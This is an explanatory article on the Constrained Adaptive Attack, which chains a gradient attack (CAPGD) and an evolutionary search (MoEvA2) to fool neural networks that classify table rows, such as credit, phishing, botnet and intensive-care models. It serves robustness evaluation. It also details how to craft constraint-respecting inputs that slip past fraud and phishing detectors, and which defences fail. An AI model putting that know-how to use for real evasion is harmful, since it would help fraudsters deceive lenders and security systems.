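# The Constrained Adaptive Attack: combining gradient and evolutionary search against tabular models

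## Adversarial examples in tabular data and how robustness is measured

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) tests how easily an adversary can fool a neural network that classifies the rows of a table. It combines two attacks (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, 2024). CAPGD, a fast attack that follows the model's gradient, runs on every row. MoEvA2, a slow evolutionary search, then runs only on the rows where CAPGD failed. How much this combination gains, and how close it comes to the strongest possible attacker, depends on what counts as a successful attack, which is harder to define for tables than for images.

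Tabular data are records with named columns, such as loan applications, summaries of network traffic or hospital charts. Suppose a lender's neural network scores each loan application for the risk of default and rejects those above some threshold. An evasion attack changes only the input, not the trained network. A rejected applicant might ask for slightly less money, or close an account or two, to find a version of the application that the network accepts. If the original rejection was correct and the risk of default hasn't changed, the accepted version is an adversarial example, because the network misclassifies it.

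Most research on such attacks concerns images, where almost any slight change to the pixels yields another possible image. A slight change to a table row, however, can produce a row that could not exist. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), a standard attack from image research, against one network trained on loans and another trained on network traffic. PGD flipped the label of 22.2% of the loan rows and all of the traffic rows, but every flipped row broke the rules of its dataset. The team then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver, which looked for a nearby row that obeyed the rules. On the traffic data the solver always found one, but the network classified all of these rows correctly. Repairing rows after the attack did not work here, so the attack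 has to account for the rules while it searches.

### Domain constraints and penalties

Domain constraints are the rules a row must obey to be possible in reality, and the full set is usually written Ω. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint on CAA, sorts them into four kinds, including immutability, boundary and type constraints. Immutability constraints name the features that an attacker cannot change. In the loan data, these are the 19 features that the lender, Lending Club, controls. Boundary constraints give each feature a minimum and a maximum value. For the loans, the researchers used the extremes in the training data, which is convenient, but a genuine applicant could fall outside them. Type constraints say whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical. The number of bank accounts, for example, must be a whole number.

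Relation constraints tie features to one another, and they cause most of the trouble. A simple one in the loan data is

open_accounts ≤ total_accounts

since nobody can have more accounts open than they have in all. A harder one fixes the monthly instalment *I* from the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *R* and the number of months *T*:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14 over 36 months, or 222.44 over 60 months. If an attacker changes the term from 36 to 60 months but leaves the instalment alone, the result is a loan that cannot exist, even if each value looks plausible by itself.

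The 2021 framework has a small language for writing such rules. Expressions combine constants and features using arithmetic, and formulas compare two expressions or join other formulas with "and" or "or". An expression can also refer to a feature's value in the original row, which allows rules such as the one in the traffic data that lets an attacker add connections but not remove them.

A search algorithm needs more than a verdict of legal or illegal, because it has to know whether it is getting warmer. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate every relation into a penalty, a number that is zero when the row satisfies the relation and grows with the size of the violation. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and the rule a = b becomes |a − b|. Two rules joined by "and" add their penalties; two joined by "or" take the smaller one. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in the conference version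 of *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, work through a rule with two parts: the term must be 36 or 60 months, and open accounts must not exceed total accounts. Its penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open_accounts − total_accounts)

A row with a term of 48 months, seven open accounts and five accounts in total has a penalty of 14, with 12 from the term and 2 from the account counts. Changing the term to 60 months and closing two accounts reduces the penalty to zero. Because the penalty adds months to accounts, a feature's units affect how heavily its violation weighs in the search.

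### The allowed changes

Legality alone would be too generous to the attacker. A rejected applicant could simply copy the application of a millionaire, which is a perfectly legal row that the network rightly accepts. So there is also a perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), on the distance between the original row *x* and the changed row *x* + δ. CAA's experiments measure it in the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The set of allowed changes is then

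Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

A valid adversarial example is a row *x* + δ, with δ in this set, that the model misclassifies.

The default limit, ε, in the CAA experiments is 0.5. The 2021 framework scales every feature from 0 to 1. On that scale, a limit of 0.5 would let one feature move by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth of theirs. It would rule out flipping a yes-or-no feature or changing the loan term from 36 to 60 months, since either change is a distance of 1. The greatest possible distance is the square root of the number of features, which is 6.86 for the loan data with its 47 model inputs and about 27.5 for the traffic data with 756. The same ε is therefore a much smaller share of the greatest possible distance in the traffic data.

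The distance limit is meant to keep the true label the same. For images, people can roughly check this by looking at both pictures. There is no equally direct check for tables, and Simonetto and colleagues assume in the 2023 preprint that the changed row keeps its label. Other researchers have proposed distances better suited to tables, but as Simonetto and colleagues point out in the CAA paper, nobody had tested those proposals against human judgement or compared them with one another. The main argument for using L2 is that it is conventional.

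### What the attacker knows

CAPGD needs the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, which shows how to change the row so that the error rises fastest. Computing this gradient requires full access to the model, known as the white-box setting. MoEvA2 needs only the model's output score, so it also works on random forests, which have no gradient. It proposes changed rows, gets the model's score for each, and generates new candidates from the better ones. The CAA experiments run it for 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, which takes about 10,000 queries per row, enough that a bank would probably notice.

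CAA runs both attacks, so it needs the white-box access that the gradient attack requires. Both attacks also assume that the attacker knows the constraints Ω, which an outsider may not. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark that uses CAA, describes a credit-scoring system in which the applicant controls some features while the bank computes others internally and keeps them secret. A monitor quarantines any row that breaks a constraint and returns a rejection. The 2023 preprint tested weaker attackers, who build the attack on a substitute model and then transfer it to the real one. Without knowledge of the constraints, they failed against the loan models. CAA is therefore better suited to a lender auditing its own model, where it is right to assume a strong attacker, than to simulating an outside fraudster.

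### Robust accuracy

The CAA experiments attack a single class in each dataset, the one that an adversary would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or bad loans. Clean accuracy is the share of rows in that class that the model classifies correctly before any attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly afterwards. Rows that the model already gets wrong are not attacked and count as errors in both measures. If an attack returns a row that breaks a constraint, the evaluation restores the original row and counts it as correctly classified.

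The model called TabTransformer, on the phishing data, makes a convenient example. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, and CAA brings it down to 8.9%. Out of 1,000 phishing addresses the model misses 64 without any help, CAA breaks another 847, and 89 survive. The attack's success rate uses only the rows that it actually tried:

success rate = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

Here that is 84.7 / 93.6, or 90.5%. The 2021 framework reports success rates and the CAA paper reports robust accuracy, so their results can be compared only after this conversion, and only where ε is the same.

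Robust accuracy counts both the model's ordinary mistakes and those the attack causes, so it can mislead. One loan model in the CAA paper has a robust accuracy of 12.1% after defensive training, but its clean accuracy is only 15.6%. CAA succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the rows it tried, and the model was close to useless before the attack. The score can also be misleadingly high. A model that labelled every address as phishing would score 100%, because the measure ignores legitimate addresses.

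### The worst case

Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model classifies correctly and that no change in Δ(x) can cause it to misclassify. It is the robust accuracy that remains against an ideal attacker, who finds a valid adversarial example whenever one exists. It depends on the model, the data, Ω and ε, but not on any attack algorithm.

The robust accuracy measured with any real attack is an upper bound on this worst-case value. When an attack breaks a row, it produces an adversarial example, and anyone can check that the example obeys Ω, lies within ε and gets the wrong label. The ideal attacker would also have broken that row, so the rows a real attack breaks are a subset of those that can be broken. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example to find, or the search may have stopped too early or looked in the wrong place. A lower bound requires proof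 that no valid adversarial example exists, which exact methods are designed to provide.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on how long the attack runs. In the 2021 study, MoEvA2 with 100 generations succeeded on 12.92% of the botnet traffic rows that a neural network had classified correctly. With 500 generations it succeeded on 99.48%, and with 1,000 on all of them. Stopping at 100 generations would have put the network's robustness on those rows at 87% instead of zero.

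Even a worst-case measurement of robustness is only as accurate as its constraint set Ω. If the researchers have overlooked a rule, some of the "valid" examples are impossible in practice and the model is safer than the figure suggests. Constraints that are too strict exclude examples that could occur, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### The datasets and the models

The main CAA study uses four datasets and five neural architectures, which makes 20 settings.

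| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Relation constraints | Class attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses |
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 | Rejected loans |
| CTU | Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | Botnet traffic |
| WIDS | Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 | Patients who died |

Feature and constraint counts differ slightly between papers. TabularBench lists 9 constraints for LCLD and 31 for WIDS. LCLD's 28 features are counted as 47 elsewhere, most likely because the larger number includes a separate column for each category. "Rejected loans" is also an imprecise description, since LCLD contains only loans that Lending Club granted, and the attacked class is the loans that borrowers failed to repay.

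A dataset's number of constraints is a poor guide to how difficult they are. Of URL's 14 constraints, half are linear, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the address that contains it. The other half are if-then rules, such as the rule that an address containing "http" must contain a slash. LCLD has only ten constraints, but seven are non-linear, including the instalment formula. CTU has by far the most constraints, and 324 of its 756 features are immutable.

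The architectures come from a survey of neural networks for tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues report that the architectures perform as well as XGBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on these four tasks. The last four columns give clean accuracy, the percentage of examples from the attacked class that are classified correctly before any attack.

| Architecture | Main idea | URL | LCLD | CTU | WIDS |
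|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Self-attention turns categories into context-dependent vectors | 93.6 | 69.5 | 95.3 | 75.5 |
| RLN | Learned regularisation of the weights gives a very sparse network | 94.4 | 68.3 | 97.8 | 77.5 |
| VIME | Encoders first learn from the data without labels | 92.5 | 67.0 | 95.1 | 72.3 |
| STG | Random gates select the features to use | 93.3 | 66.4 | 95.3 | 77.6 |
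| TabNet | A chain of sub-networks picks features step by step | 93.4 | 67.4 | 96.1 | 79.7 |

Before the attack, the five models' accuracies on any one dataset differ by at most 7.4 percentage points. Large differences in their robust accuracy therefore come almost entirely from the attack.

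## The gradient attack and the evolutionary search that CAA combines

CAPGD and MoEvA2 both search for valid adversarial examples. CAPGD moves a single row along the model's gradient, while MoEvA2 keeps a population of 200 rows and improves it by trial and error. Both use the penalties to steer towards valid rows, but CAPGD combines the penalties and the model's error into one number, whereas MoEvA2 scores them separately.

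### CAPGD

Ordinary PGD changes a row in small steps, each in the direction that raises the model's error fastest, and pulls the row back whenever it strays beyond ε. CPGD, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts the penalties from the error, so that it tries to maximise

L(x) = error(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over the constraints ω in Ω

A step that fools the model a little more but badly breaks a rule now lowers L. Immutable features stay fixed because the attack sets their part of the gradient to zero.

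CPGD rarely succeeded, and in the CAA paper Simonetto and colleagues suspected four causes. Its steps shrink on a fixed schedule, it ignores whether they are helping, it does not check the constraints along the way, and it always starts from the original row. CAPGD is their attempt to fix all four. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size η to a provisional row *z*, then blends that step with the previous move:

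z = P(x_k + η · ∇L(x_k))

x_(k+1) = R(P(x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_(k−1))))

Here P pulls a row back to within ε of the original, and R is a repair step. The 0.25 term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move to reduce zigzagging when the gradient keeps changing direction.

CAPGD runs for 10 iterations by default, with checkpoints at iterations 3 and 5 and then after every iteration. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. At each checkpoint, CAPGD halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L. It also halves η if the best L so far has not improved since the last checkpoint and η did not change at that checkpoint. The paper's text reverses the 75% condition, but its formula halves the step when too few steps succeed, which is the sensible reading. The attack returns the row with the highest L, which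 need not be the last one.

The repair step recomputes any feature that an equation defines. For example, if a step lowers a 36-month loan at 1% a month from 10,000 to 9,500, the repair changes the monthly instalment from 332.14 to 315.54. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues also round whole-number features back towards their original values, so that rounding cannot push a feature past its limit. They repair only equations with a single feature on the left-hand side, and they call the repair of inequalities and more complicated equations an open problem. CAPGD relies on the penalties alone for those. Since the repair comes after P, it can also push a row slightly beyond ε. If it does, CAA's final check rejects the row.

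CAPGD runs from both the original row and a random point within ε of it. The original row is legal, but a search that starts there can quickly get trapped among illegal rows, in which case the search from the random point may still succeed.

Simonetto and colleagues removed these changes one at a time to find out which mattered. These are the robust accuracies for TabNet, where several of the effects are largest. Higher accuracy means a weaker attack.

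| Version of CAPGD | URL | LCLD | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.3 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| No repair at each iteration | 19.2 | 30.4 | 10.1 |
| No start from the original row | 27.6 | 33.1 | 20.7 |
| No random start | 29.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| No adaptive step size | 34.4 | 7.3 | 42.3 |

The repair helps only on LCLD, the dataset with equations such as the instalment formula. The adaptive step size matters most on the hospital data, where removing it quadruples the robust accuracy. On CTU no component makes a difference, because every version of CAPGD, including the complete one, fails on every row.

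### MoEvA2

MoEvA2 tries to minimise three scores. A row is a valid adversarial example when all three meet their thresholds.

| Score | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | The model's probability for the attacked class | Below the model's decision threshold *t* |
| g₂ | L2 distance from the original row | At most ε |
| g₃ | Total penalty over all constraints | Exactly 0 |

The search does not need *t*, since a lower probability is always better. It also does not need a weight for constraint violations relative to probability, which CPGD and CAPGD implicitly set when they subtract one from the other.

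Three separate scores don't give a single ranking, so MoEvA2 compares rows by Pareto dominance. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Here are three candidates with made-up scores, for a model with a decision threshold of 0.5 and a perturbation limit of 0.5.

| Row (invented) | Probability g₁ | Distance g₂ | Penalty g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
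| B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 2 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

A beats B on all three scores, so A dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A has the lower probability and C is closer to the original. A and C form the first Pareto front, the set of rows that no other row dominates, and B falls into the second. Only A is a valid adversarial example, because the model still classifies C correctly and B breaks a constraint.

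A row can therefore be non-dominated without being a useful adversarial example. If B had a probability of 0.20, it would join the first front even though it breaks a constraint. The unchanged original row is also in the first front, because its distance and penalty are zero and every changed row is further away. MoEvA2 looks for different trade-offs between the three scores, and only some of them are valid examples.

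The search for a single original row goes as follows.

1. Fill the population with copies of the original. In preliminary trials, Simonetto and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from random rows, because the original already obeys every constraint.
2. Choose parents. The main text of the 2021 paper describes a binary tournament, which draws two rows and prefers the one that dominates the other. The pseudocode in its appendix picks parents at random.
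3. Combine pairs of parents by two-point crossover, which cuts both rows at the same two places and swaps the stretch between the cuts.
4. Alter the children by polynomial mutation, which nudges feature values at random and makes small changes more likely than large ones. It leaves immutable features alone and keeps the others within their boundaries.
5. Add the children to the population, score every row, and keep the best 200.
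6. Repeat from step 2 until the generations run out.

In the first generation all the rows are identical, so crossover has no effect and all the variety comes from mutation. Later, crossover is useful because children can inherit values that already work together, though this is not guaranteed. Suppose one parent has five open accounts out of seven and the other has three out of four. A child that inherits both features from the same parent gets a valid pair, but if a cut falls between them, the child may get five open accounts out of four, which is invalid.

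In step 5, with the default settings, MoEvA2 chooses 200 survivors from 200 existing rows and 100 children. It sorts all 300 into fronts and admits whole fronts in order until the next one doesn't fit. It fills the remaining places from that front using reference directions, which represent different balances between the three scores. Choosing rows near different directions keeps the population from clustering around one balance.

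This method comes from a family of algorithms called NSGA, for non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. Deb and Jain (2014), in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Using Reference-Point-Based Nondominated Sorting Approach, Part I*, introduced the version with reference points, NSGA-III. MoEvA2 uses a variant, R-NSGA-III, that concentrates on preferred trade-offs. There is some theoretical reason to avoid the older and more popular NSGA-II when there are three scores. Wietheger and Doerr, who gave the first mathematical running-time analysis of NSGA-III, cite a proof that NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the Pareto front on a simple three-objective problem, even after exponentially many iterations. The proof does not show how either algorithm would perform on loan applications.

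MoEvA2 returns its last population with the three scores of each row, so a single run can produce many valid examples or none. It could also find a valid example and then lose it, because when the first front has more than 200 rows, selection by reference directions may discard the valid ones. Dominance alone can't cause this loss, since a row that dominates a valid example has scores at least as low and therefore meets the same three thresholds. CAPGD has a similar weakness, because the row with the highest L may be badly misclassified but still break a constraint slightly.

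MoEvA2 searches for much longer than CAPGD. It runs 100 generations by default and calls the model about 10,000 times per row, while CAPGD computes about 20 gradients, 10 from each starting point.

### The 2021 results

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues also ran CPGD and MoEvA2 against the two networks on which PGD and the solver had failed. The table gives the percentage of attacked rows for which each method produced a legal row within ε, a misclassified row, and a row that was both.

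| Dataset | Attack | Legal and within ε | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| LCLD | PGD and solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LCLD | CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| CTU | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU | PGD and solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU | CPGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| CTU | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

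On the loan data, unlike the traffic data, the solver usually could not find a row within ε that satisfied the constraints, and the model misclassified none of the 2.43% it did find. The solver takes the constraints into account but not the model, so it can undo the change that caused the misclassification.

CPGD considers both legality and misclassification, and it succeeded on 9.85% of the loan rows. The two goals seem to conflict, because if they were independent, their rates of 61.68% and 22.03% would give a success rate of about 13.6%. On the traffic data, the penalties cut the misclassified share from PGD's 100% to 17.57% without producing a single legal row. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 hardly helped, raising CPGD's success rate to 10.75% on the loan data and leaving it at zero on the traffic data.

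MoEvA2 passed an 84% success rate on the LCLD loan data after only 12 generations. It also worked on random forests, which CPGD cannot attack, with success rates of 41.51% on LCLD, 31.89% on URL and 5.41% on CTU. An earlier random forest attack, which ignores the constraints, reached 8.50% on URL and 0% on LCLD and CTU.

MoEvA2 had very generous settings on the traffic data, so its result there is weaker evidence of the attack's strength. The perturbation limit was 4, eight times the default in the CAA experiments, and the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100. The 97.48% on the loans is more impressive because the limit there was 0.2, less than half of CAA's default. The samples also differed greatly in size, at 4,000 loans and 389 botnet rows.

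### Where each attack gets stuck

A gradient attack follows the local slope of L, which is less reliable when there are many constraints. The original row satisfies every constraint, so its penalties are all zero and the first step follows only the gradient of the model's error. That step usually violates some constraints, and the penalty gradients must then move the row back toward satisfying them. Simonetto and colleagues attribute CPGD's failure on CTU to the dataset's 360 constraints, each of which adds its own gradient. These gradients can point in different or even opposite directions, so their sum may not point in a useful one. CAPGD's complete failure on the same dataset suggests that better step sizes and a second starting point do not solve this problem.

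The penalties must also have usable gradients. The 2021 version of CPGD includes only the convex penalties (roughly, those with a single valley for the search to descend into) and leaves the other constraints to a repair function. Simonetto and colleagues used this weakness as a defence by adding yes-or-no features to the data, each of which equals 1 when exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. An attacker who changes either existing feature must keep the new one consistent, but the new feature jumps between 0 and 1 and so provides no useful gradient. On the loan data, this defence cut CPGD's success rate from 9.85% to zero, while MoEvA2's fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%.

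However, hard constraints can also defeat MoEvA2. On the traffic data, the same defence cut its success rate from 100% to zero. A search that relies on random changes needs some of them to help, and few do when several features must change together in exactly the right way.

In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues measured how often each attack's output satisfied nine of the constraints on LCLD, with TabTransformer as the model. CAPGD satisfied all five equations every time. MoEvA2 satisfied three of them every time, but the other two only 31.7% and 8.2% of the time. This is probably because CAPGD recomputes the feature on the left of an equation, whereas MoEvA2's random changes almost never produce the exact value required. The percentages probably describe the candidates MoEvA2 generated, most of which would then have been wasted. They can't be the share of attacked rows for which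 it found a legal solution, because it still succeeded on 79% of the rows that the model had classified correctly.

The two attacks therefore have different weaknesses. CAPGD handles equations well but struggles when many penalties conflict, while MoEvA2 tends to cope with conflicting penalties but struggles with equations. MoEvA2 also needs far more model calls, so it makes sense to try CAPGD first, as CAA does.

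The 2021 results alone would not have justified combining the attacks, because a first stage that breaks 10% of the loan rows and none of the traffic rows saves almost no computation. The case for combining them depends on CAPGD being much better than CPGD, and Simonetto and colleagues report in the CAA paper that it is. Across all 20 settings, CPGD succeeded on 132 original rows. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 more that neither CPGD nor LowProFool, another gradient attack for tables, could break.

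That comparison probably makes CAPGD look better than it is. In a 10-iteration attack, the published formula cuts CPGD's step size tenfold after every iteration, so the steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If the gradient has unit length, as in the 2023 preprint, these steps add up to about 0.11ε, so CPGD can move only about a ninth of the distance it is allowed.

CPGD performs much better in the preprint. Simonetto and colleagues reported there that it cut the RLN model's accuracy on URL from 94.4% to 21.7%, slightly better than CAPGD, which cut it to 26.6%. In the conference paper, CPGD leaves the same model at 92.8% and CAPGD brings it down to 12.6%. Both versions state the same settings for CPGD and report the same clean accuracy for the model and the same MoEvA2 result against it, so the change most likely lies in the code. CAPGD's improvement from 26.6% to 12.6% is a safer measure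 of how much stronger CAA's first stage became between the two versions.

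## How CAA chains the two attacks, and its likeness to AutoAttack

CAA adds very few steps of its own to the two attacks it chains. Simonetto and colleagues give the whole procedure in twelve lines of pseudocode, plus a short subroutine that checks whether an attack has succeeded.

### The algorithm step by step

CAA takes the rows to attack, their true labels, the model, the constraints Ω and the limit ε, and proceeds as follows.

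1. Check the original rows and set aside those that the model already misclassifies. The others become the candidates.
2. Run CAPGD on every candidate.
3. Check CAPGD's output. Keep each row that passes, and drop its original from the candidates.
4. Run MoEvA2 on the remaining candidates, which are the surviving examples.
5. Check MoEvA2's output in the same way.
6. Return the rows from step 1, all the successes, and the originals that neither attack could break.

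A row passes the check only if it is a valid adversarial example, meaning that it satisfies Ω, the model misclassifies it, and it lies within ε of the original. Both attacks can return rows that fail one of these conditions.

The pseudocode has MoEvA2 return a single row for each candidate but omits how that row is chosen from the final population of 200. An implementation must either pick one row or check them all. Checking them all is safer, since the row with the lowest probability for the attacked class may violate the constraints while another is valid.

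Step 1 uses the same check to compare each original with itself. The distance is zero and a genuine row should satisfy Ω, so the result depends only on the label. There could be rare exceptions in the loan data, where the boundaries come from the training set. A misclassified test loan with a value outside those boundaries would fail the check and be attacked, although the paper's main text says misclassified rows are not attacked.

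For convenience, step 6 also returns the original inputs that the attack failed to break, so the output has one row for every input row. The share of these rows that the model classifies correctly is the robust accuracy. Researchers can also feed the output to a second model to see whether the attack transfers.

On the phishing data, TabNet's clean accuracy is 93.4%, and its robust accuracy is 19.3% under CAPGD alone and 11.0% under CAA. At those rates, out of 1,000 phishing addresses, TabNet would misclassify 66 before any attack. CAPGD would cause another 741 errors, and the evolutionary search that follows it in CAA would cause 83 more, leaving 110 classified correctly.

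| Stage | Rows going in | Rows misclassified | Rows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the originals | 1,000 | 66 | 934 |
| CAPGD | 934 | 741 | 193 |
| MoEvA2 | 193 | 83 | 110 |

This split is calculated from means over five runs; Simonetto and colleagues do not report it themselves. It assumes that CAPGD does as well inside CAA as alone, which is reasonable because CAA runs both attacks with their usual settings. The standard deviations are about half a percentage point, or five or six rows here.

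MoEvA2 breaks 43% of the 193 rows that survive CAPGD. When it runs alone on all the rows that TabNet classifies correctly, it breaks 81%. The rows that survive CAPGD are therefore harder than average for MoEvA2 too, even though the two attacks search differently.

### Why the order affects only the cost

If CAPGD breaks a row, CAA stores the result and nothing later can undo it. If CAPGD fails on a row that MoEvA2 would break alone, CAA passes the row on and MoEvA2 breaks it. CAA fails only where both attacks would fail. Writing B for the set of rows that an attack breaks,

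B(CAA) = B(CAPGD) ∪ B(MoEvA2)

This requires that the check never accept an invalid row, because CAA would then count a false success and not pass that row to MoEvA2. MoEvA2 must also treat each row the same way inside CAA as it does when run alone, which is exactly true only if the random draws for each row are fixed. If the rows share a random number generator, removing some of them can change the draws for the rest, so MoEvA2 may succeed on a row in one run and fail on it in another.

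The guarantee still holds on average. Suppose CAPGD breaks a particular row with probability *a* and MoEvA2 breaks it with probability *m*, independently of each other. CAA then breaks it with probability

1 − (1 − a)(1 − m)

which is at least as large as either *a* or *m*.

The published results fit this account. On CTU, CAPGD breaks no rows, so MoEvA2 receives every candidate, and CAA and MoEvA2 have identical robust accuracy for all five models, including the variation between runs (40.8 ± 4.7% for VIME). In the other 15 settings, CAA's robust accuracy is always lower than that of either attack. Any two attacks chained this way would at least match the better one, so this result alone is not evidence of a clever design. The size of the improvement depends on how many rows only one of the attacks can break.

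The union is the same in either order, so running MoEvA2 first would break the same rows, but at a much higher cost. Let c₁ be CAPGD's cost per row and p₁ the share of rows it breaks, and let c₂ and p₂ be the same quantities for MoEvA2. The average cost per row is

CAPGD first: c₁ + (1 − p₁) · c₂

MoEvA2 first: c₂ + (1 − p₂) · c₁

CAPGD should go first whenever c₁/p₁ is less than c₂/p₂, that is, whenever it needs less computation per broken row. For TabNet on the phishing data, CAPGD's 20 gradients take about 40 passes through the network, since each needs one forward and one backward pass. MoEvA2 takes about 10,000 forward passes. Running CAPGD first takes about 2,100 passes per row on average, compared with just over 10,000 when MoEvA2 goes first, though the measured saving in seconds is smaller. On CTU, where p₁ is zero, CAPGD's running time is wasted.

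The order also determines which adversarial example CAA returns when both attacks can succeed on a row. This doesn't affect robust accuracy, but it could matter to someone who transfers the examples to another model or trains on them.

### What MoEvA2 doesn't inherit

CAPGD only shortens the list of rows that MoEvA2 has to attack. MoEvA2 still starts from copies of the original row, as it does when run alone. Suppose CAPGD finds a version of a loan application that the model accepts, but the number of open accounts exceeds the total number of accounts by one. CAA discards this near miss, even though it might be a good starting point for the evolutionary search.

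If CAPGD's near misses were added to the first population, MoEvA2 might need only a small mutation to fix the account numbers. However, the search would also take a different path and could miss an example that the ordinary search would have found, so the union guarantee would no longer hold. The 2021 trials favoured copies of the original over random rows, but they don't show whether near misses would help, because CAPGD's output is far from random.

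### From three attacks to two

CAA originally had three stages. In the November 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues ran CPGD, then CAPGD, then MoEvA2, which they described as going from the least computation to the most. Including CPGD made sense at the time, because it often beat CAPGD, the other gradient attack. The preprint covers three architectures on three datasets, each with ordinary and with defensive training, which makes 18 models. CPGD left lower robust accuracy than CAPGD on ten of them and higher on two, and the two attacks tied on the other six.

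The preprint illustrates the chain with TabTransformer on the loan data, but the percentages are confusing. It reports that CPGD breaks 17.3% of the rows, CAPGD adds 15.1%, and MoEvA2 adds 65.5%. It also gives the two gradient attacks' combined share as 43.3%, although 17.3 and 15.1 add up to only 32.4. In the full results, CAPGD alone has a success rate of 32.4%, so the 15.1% is probably just the difference between CAPGD's and CPGD's separate success rates. The 43.3% would then be the share of rows that at least one gradient attack breaks, and 65.5% would be MoEvA2's success rate on the remaining 56.7%. This reading gives a total of 80.4%, close to the 80.9% that the results imply for CAA. CPGD would add 10.9 percentage points to CAPGD's 32.4%.

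By the 2024 paper, there was no longer a reason to include CPGD, because CAPGD broke every row that CPGD broke. But this comparison used a version of CPGD that performed much worse than the preprint's, so it does not show whether the stronger version would still have added something to the improved CAPGD.

The change made little difference to CAA's overall strength. These are the three models' robust accuracies on the phishing data in both versions.

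| Model | CPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2023 | CAA, 2023 (three stages) | CAPGD, 2024 | CAA, 2024 (two stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 21.7 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 21.8 | 19.3 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| VIME | 54.7 | 58.2 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 49.5 |

CAPGD improved on all three models, but CAA's gain was clear only on RLN. On the other two models, most of the extra rows that CAPGD broke in 2024 were ones CPGD or MoEvA2 had already broken in 2023.

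The check also looks different in the two versions. The preprint's pseudocode tests the label and the constraints but not the distance. Without a distance test, MoEvA2 could succeed by moving far beyond ε, since distance is only one of its three scores. The missing test is probably an omission from the pseudocode, because MoEvA2's robust accuracy on the phishing and botnet data is the same in both versions to the last published digit. That would be unlikely if only one of them had enforced the limit.

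### AutoAttack

The best-known ensemble of this kind is AutoAttack, a robustness test for image classifiers that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Researchers had published many defences that looked strong only because the attacks used to test them were weak or badly tuned. Croce and Hein wanted a fixed test that anyone could run on a new defence without adjusting it. They list its four attacks in this order:

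| Attack | Method | Uses gradients | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises the model's cross-entropy error within ε | Yes | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class within ε | Yes | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | Yes | 100 iterations for each of 9 classes |
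| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | No | 5,000 queries |

CAPGD is based directly on APGD (short for Auto-PGD), from which it takes its checkpoints, 75% rule, initial step of 2ε and momentum weight. The one difference in the step-size rule is that APGD also returns to the best point found so far when it halves its step, whereas CAPGD, in the 2024 pseudocode, continues from its current point. The 2023 preprint, however, describes CAPGD as returning to the best point too.

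The two versions of APGD differ in the loss that they maximise. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, has almost no gradient when the model is very confident in the correct class. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant creates this confidence without changing a single decision, so a fragile model can appear robust. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) avoids the problem. If *z* stands for the model's raw class scores, *y* for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, then

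DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

A constant that multiplies every score cancels out, but the formula needs at least three classes, and AutoAttack's targeted version needs at least four. CAA's datasets have two classes, so this part of AutoAttack could not run on them even if they had no constraints.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it, so its result is a union, like CAA's. Running each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break gives the same result. Croce and Hein also report a separate result for each attack, which requires running all four on every image.

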